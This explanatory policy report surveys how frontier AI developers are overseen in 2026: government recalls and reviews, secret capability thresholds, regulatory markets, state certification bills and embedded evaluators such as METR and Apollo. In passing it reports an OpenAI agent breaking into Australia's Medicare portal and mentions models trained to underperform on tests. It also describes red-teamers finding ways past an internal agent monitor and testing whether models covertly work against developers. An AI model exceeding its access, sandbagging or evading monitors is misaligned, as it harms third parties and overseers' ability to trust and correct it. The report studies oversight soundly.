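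In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government and others to test its safeguards, but Commerce still ordered the recall. By the same calculation, if a review lowers the chance of a recall only from 20 to 12 percent, it saves the developer $80 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. The White House could make the review more attractive without compelling anyone by promising not to recall a model it had cleared unless new evidence appeared, but it has announced no such promise.

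Secret thresholds can also lead companies to seek reviews they do not need. Suppose a developer's model is well below the classified threshold. If the developer knew this, it might put *p* at 1 percent and release the model at once. If it has to guess, it might put *p* at 15 percent and join the queue for review. The Next Web describes the combination of secret thresholds and the 30-day preview as a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

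So the government has no general licensing power in law, but the largest closed-model developers have good reason to behave as if it did. The incentive is much weaker for developers of open models, which the framework does not cover, and for companies whose models are clearly too weak to raise concern.

The Center for American Progress accepts that an administration may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries that nobody can check how officials use this power. It gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing the Democrats. It also points to the administration's other dispute with Anthropic, over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. There is no public evidence that officials have picked partners for political reasons, but such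 evidence would be unlikely to emerge while the partners' names are secret. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### What has to be secret

The main argument for secrecy, set out by Campus Technology, is that detailed tests of offensive ability could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. Developers who know a threshold also have a reason to aim just below it, as BIS suspected front companies of doing with its transistor limit for chips. An AI company could train a model to do badly on a published test, then recover the ability with a little more training.

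These arguments justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the rest of the framework. Disclosing which office chooses partners, what evidence it requires and how long it takes would not help anyone write an attack, and neither would offering an appeal procedure. BIS already divides its information this way for chip plants, with a public list and private letters.

Whether to publish partners' names is a harder decision. Hackers could use a published list to find organizations with access to an unreleased model, and a small utility might be easier to break into than the developer. But Anthropic named its first Glasswing partners when it announced the project. Officials could publish the names once the model is publicly available, when there is little reason to steal access. Outsiders could then see whether officials kept choosing the same well-connected companies.

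Keeping everything private also hurts people outside the process. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the covered companies, the evaluation criteria and the trusted partners were all undisclosed. According to Nolan, smaller developers fear that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start. Customers cannot tell what a model had to do to pass. The senators said that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

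The public has also lost some information about government testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to publish reports on the models it reviewed, but administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre's new name includes "Super Intelligence". PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

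The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, starts from the principle that nobody should accept the outputs of advanced AI entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The principle also applies to choosing partners. For each model, officials could publish how many organisations applied and were accepted, how long the decisions took and how many partners later lost access. They could also let an inspector general with the right security clearance compare a sample of accepted and rejected applications. Neither step would reveal anything about the classified test.

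## Private bodies that would certify AI developers

The government review under the June 2026 executive order covers the cyber capabilities of models close to release. On most other safety questions, such as what a developer's models do inside its own systems, officials still rely largely on the developer's word. Two events in 2026 show why many people want outside checks.

In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors did not. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cited this decision. The change is defensible, because a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic has also since chosen to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as its chief executive,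 Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. But the company had written the commitments itself and could drop them without anyone else's agreement.

In June an OpenAI agent, a model that uses other software to carry out tasks, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An assessor who could read OpenAI's incident records might have noticed the breach sooner, but that would have helped Australia only if the assessor was allowed or required to report it.

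### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments should license private organisations to regulate AI companies. They set the idea out again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in five steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants. In banking, for example, it could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit.
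2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. To get one, a regulator must show that its approach achieves the outcomes.
3. The government requires every AI company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and can switch.
4. The regulator turns the outcomes into technical requirements and applies them to its clients.
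5. The government tests the results. It can suspend the licence of a regulator that fails, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Suppose two banks use AI models to decide who gets a loan, and the government requires each bank to approve at least a certain share of qualified applicants from poor areas. One private regulator might test its bank's model on invented applications every month, while another might require a simpler model that its staff can inspect line by line. The government does not need to know which method is better, as long as both banks meet the threshold.

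A private regulator would go further than FedRAMP by writing the technical requirements as well as testing against them. The attraction is that specialists can change a technical test in weeks, whereas a government may need years to change a regulation.

### Whether regulators would compete by being lenient

A developer that can choose and switch regulators has a reason to pick the least demanding one. The Gujarat factories did something similar with their pollution auditors. Clark and Hadfield reply that regulators would have to compete on price and convenience rather than on the quality of their oversight, because each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence.

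The reply works only if the government can tell a good regulator from a bad one by its outcomes. In lending it probably can, because a large bank makes thousands of decisions a month and a lenient regulator's results would soon look different. Serious AI accidents are much rarer. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year under a strict regulator and a 3 percent chance under a lenient one. If each regulator has ten clients, the strict one has a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of a clean record after three years, and the lenient one has a 40 percent chance (0.97³⁰).

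So the lenient regulator has a good chance of keeping its licence, although its clients are three times as dangerous. The strict regulator also has a 26 percent chance of having a disaster on its record. The government could do better by measuring something more frequent, such as how often a developer's agents enter systems without permission. But it would often depend on the developer to report these incidents, and the Medicare case shows how long such news can take to arrive. A safer measure would be one that officials produce themselves, for example by attacking a developer's safeguards and counting how many attacks succeed.

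### How to pay for real scrutiny

The government can also influence private regulators through how it pays them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out as players copy the most successful ones. It compares two ways of paying regulators. "Bounty incentives" pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. "Vigilant incentives" pay it unless it fails to detect unsafe behaviour that it should have found.

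In the model, bounties failed to motivate regulators to work hard because developers adapt. A developer with a thorough regulator learns to behave safely, so the regulator catches no violations and earns no bounties.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a thorough examination costs a regulator $2 million more than a cursory one, and a developer behaves safely under a thorough regulator but takes risks under a cursory one. The reward is $10 million in either system.

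| Payment | Thorough regulator | Cursory regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour | −$2 million | $0 |
| Vigilant, government discovers 10 percent of misses | $8 million | $9 million |
| Vigilant, government discovers 50 percent of misses | $8 million | $5 million |

Under the bounty, neither regulator catches anything, and the cursory one at least saves its money. Vigilant payment rewards thoroughness, but only if the government discovers enough of the failures that cursory regulators miss. If *F* is the fee, *c* the extra cost of a thorough examination and *d* the chance that the government discovers a miss, thoroughness pays when

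*d* × *F* > *c*

Here *d* has to be above 20 percent. A larger fee can make up for a lower chance of discovery, but if the government never discovers a miss, no fee is large enough.

The case against bounties assumes that developers adjust their behaviour to their regulator. If they took the same risks under every regulator, a thorough regulator would catch them and collect the bounty. The assumption seems reasonable for AI, because a developer knows what access it has given an assessor and can see what the assessor asks for. But the argument is theoretical, and nobody has tried either payment scheme on AI companies. The closest real-world evidence comes from the unannounced re-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat.

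### California's SB 813

State legislators have tried to put a voluntary version of the idea into law. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes this version, describes how it works. The government sets safety outcomes, licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and AI companies may opt in. Clark and Hadfield would have required developers to buy oversight. A voluntary scheme needs another way to get them to take part, and the main incentive offered has been protection from lawsuits.

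Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, and Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an initial version that gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's history, includes another 2025 version that gave developers weaker protection. If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to prove otherwise.

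That version also had safeguards. The attorney general would designate a certifier for three years at a time and make rules on conflicts of interest. Each applicant had to submit a plan for reducing specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The certifier had to withdraw certification from a model that no longer met its requirements. The developer was protected only if its model was certified when the injury happened, so withdrawal would have ended its protection for later injuries.

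This would have given certifiers a powerful sanction but good reason not to use it. Withdrawing a certificate would have exposed the certifier's own client to lawsuits and probably lost the certifier that client's business. Developers would also have had strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since they would have received the same protection from any of them. The main check on these incentives was the three-year term, which would have forced certifiers to qualify again.

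The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, according to a California Legislature analysis. The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would change the type of legal protection.

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, in a much weaker form. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also set up working groups to help identify standards. Each organisation will report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. CalMatters' summary of the enacted law mentions neither protection from lawsuits nor a duty for developers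 to hire a verifier.

California has therefore agreed to approve certifiers without giving anyone a legal reason to hire them. Dropping the protection from lawsuits removed the worst incentive, which was for developers to seek certification as an easy way to avoid liability. Customers and insurers could still create demand by requiring verification. The working groups may be the most useful part of the law, because buyers cannot compare two certificates unless both certifiers tested for the same things.

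### Bills in other states

Virginia has chosen to study the idea first. According to Fathom (2026), Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a bill that passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. It required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for verification organisations. Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* also required the commission, if it recommended a framework, to examine whether the state could license the organisations and which agency could run the scheme. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026.

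According to Fathom, Connecticut's legislature passed House Bill 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot programme in which verifiers would check AI products against standards set by the state. It is unclear whether the bill became law. An August list of enacted laws by the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes Virginia's bill but not Connecticut's.

Ohio's House Bill 628 includes the legal incentive that California dropped. Citizen Portal reported from a committee hearing that a draft provision would create a rebuttable presumption in court for developers that complete verification. A supporter named Wilson told the committee that public schools and healthcare buyers would probably be early users, because they might prefer suppliers with a verification mark. Wilson compared the model to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety.

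A toaster's safety certificate stays accurate because the toaster's parts don't change. An AI company, however, may update its model, change the instructions it runs under or connect it to new tools several times in a few months. To stay accurate, its certificate would have to lapse with each significant change, or the verifier would have to keep checking.

### METR inside Anthropic

While states have been writing rules for future verifiers, AI companies have given some outside assessors internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees.

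春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, a place to work and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment team. They cannot see customer data, material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality or the internal design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because the assessors also work with its competitors and could leak it, but it may share details that matter for judging a risk. The six also have to keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

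Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic chooses for a narrow study, and need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, which has the broadest access and the same publication rights as the middle tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers how much access it had and whether it thinks a removal was justified.

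#### Who pays

Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its list of updates. Unlike a FedRAMP assessor, it therefore does not need client fees to keep operating.

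METR needs cooperation from the companies it assesses. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, relied on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Because METR is funded by donations, it doesn't have to fear losing income from these companies, but it could still lose access if one stopped inviting it.

Anthropic pays other evaluators. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or the government should pay evaluators in the long run, but it pays Accenture directly because neither option exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access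 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

#### What METR has found

METR has criticised its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report that rated catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, had been low in July. But it attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk.

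In the same review, METR said that unpublished examples of worrying behaviour, and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded, led it to think the monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public version would assume. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, because METR had agreed to write it before the new terms, but made no redactions to it.

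For the November report, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

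Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, whereas the October terms allowed it to remove only agreed categories. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

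That is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster research would speed up the race that many safety researchers fear. As a result, readers have METR's conclusion but must trust its judgment for most of the reasoning. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Even so, the public learned something from the outside review that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version that METR read, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly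 two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it made Anthropic seem further from the threshold than it was.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three others, on terms narrower than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, quotes many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

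| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a further test of its monitoring is planned |
| Transluce, a research non-profit | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
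| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for the task, which may include source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model. The assignments are also short. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A team cannot notice changes made after it leaves, so these assignments are closer to audits than to the permanent presence of a bank examiner, the model that Anthropic cites.

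OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish claims based on conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a claim, Apollo can say so.

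The rule on conversations is partly justified, because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But many serious problems first come up in conversation, and the company decides whether to confirm them. The right to report a refusal is therefore important. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to four of Apollo's findings would have reason to be suspicious, even without knowing what the findings were.

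OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Its September principles include this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers similarly wait before publishing software flaws, because an early report would help attackers. Delay makes less sense when outsiders could use the finding to protect themselves, as with a breach of somebody else's system. In the Medicare case, a delay would have protected OpenAI while the Australian government remained unaware.

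AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he calls the assessors credible and welcomes OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. According to one report, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

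Some evidence suggests that short visits can find real problems. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. The testers only had to show that a particular monitor could miss a particular trick, which the company could then verify and fix, rather than judge whether the company was safe in general.

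None of these assessors certifies anything. They publish findings but cannot stop a release. Developers have no certification to lose, which removes one source of pressure but also lets them carry on after a damning report. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model itself. These problems are another obstacle to turning such work into certification.

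### Federal proposals to use government evaluators

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would rely more on government officials. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would leave the decision to the government but, like the review under the June order, would come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block a model.

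The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a compulsory version of what METR does. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like bank examiners, they would not need the company's invitation, and a developer could not remove them because it disliked a report. They could also tell other parts of the government about an incident without first asking the company.

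The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, while the early versions of SB 813 would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. If a certificate reduces liability, a developer can settle for the most lenient certifier. A developer that must pay for harm even when certified benefits more from an assessor that finds dangerous flaws before they hurt anyone. It would still prefer to hear about those flaws privately, because published findings could help people sue it.

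Government evaluators have weaknesses too. They would need people with skills that AI companies pay very well for, and a budget cut can quickly shrink a small expert office, as happened at FedRAMP. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, the government evaluators would probably not begin before the second half of 2028, while METR and the others are already working.

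A few officials with the legal right to enter any developer could also re-examine a sample of what the private assessors had examined. They would need to find enough missed problems to make a careless assessment risky, but could do so with a smaller team than the private assessors have. Vigilant payments depend on that risk, and no state bill or company agreement so far appears to provide for it.
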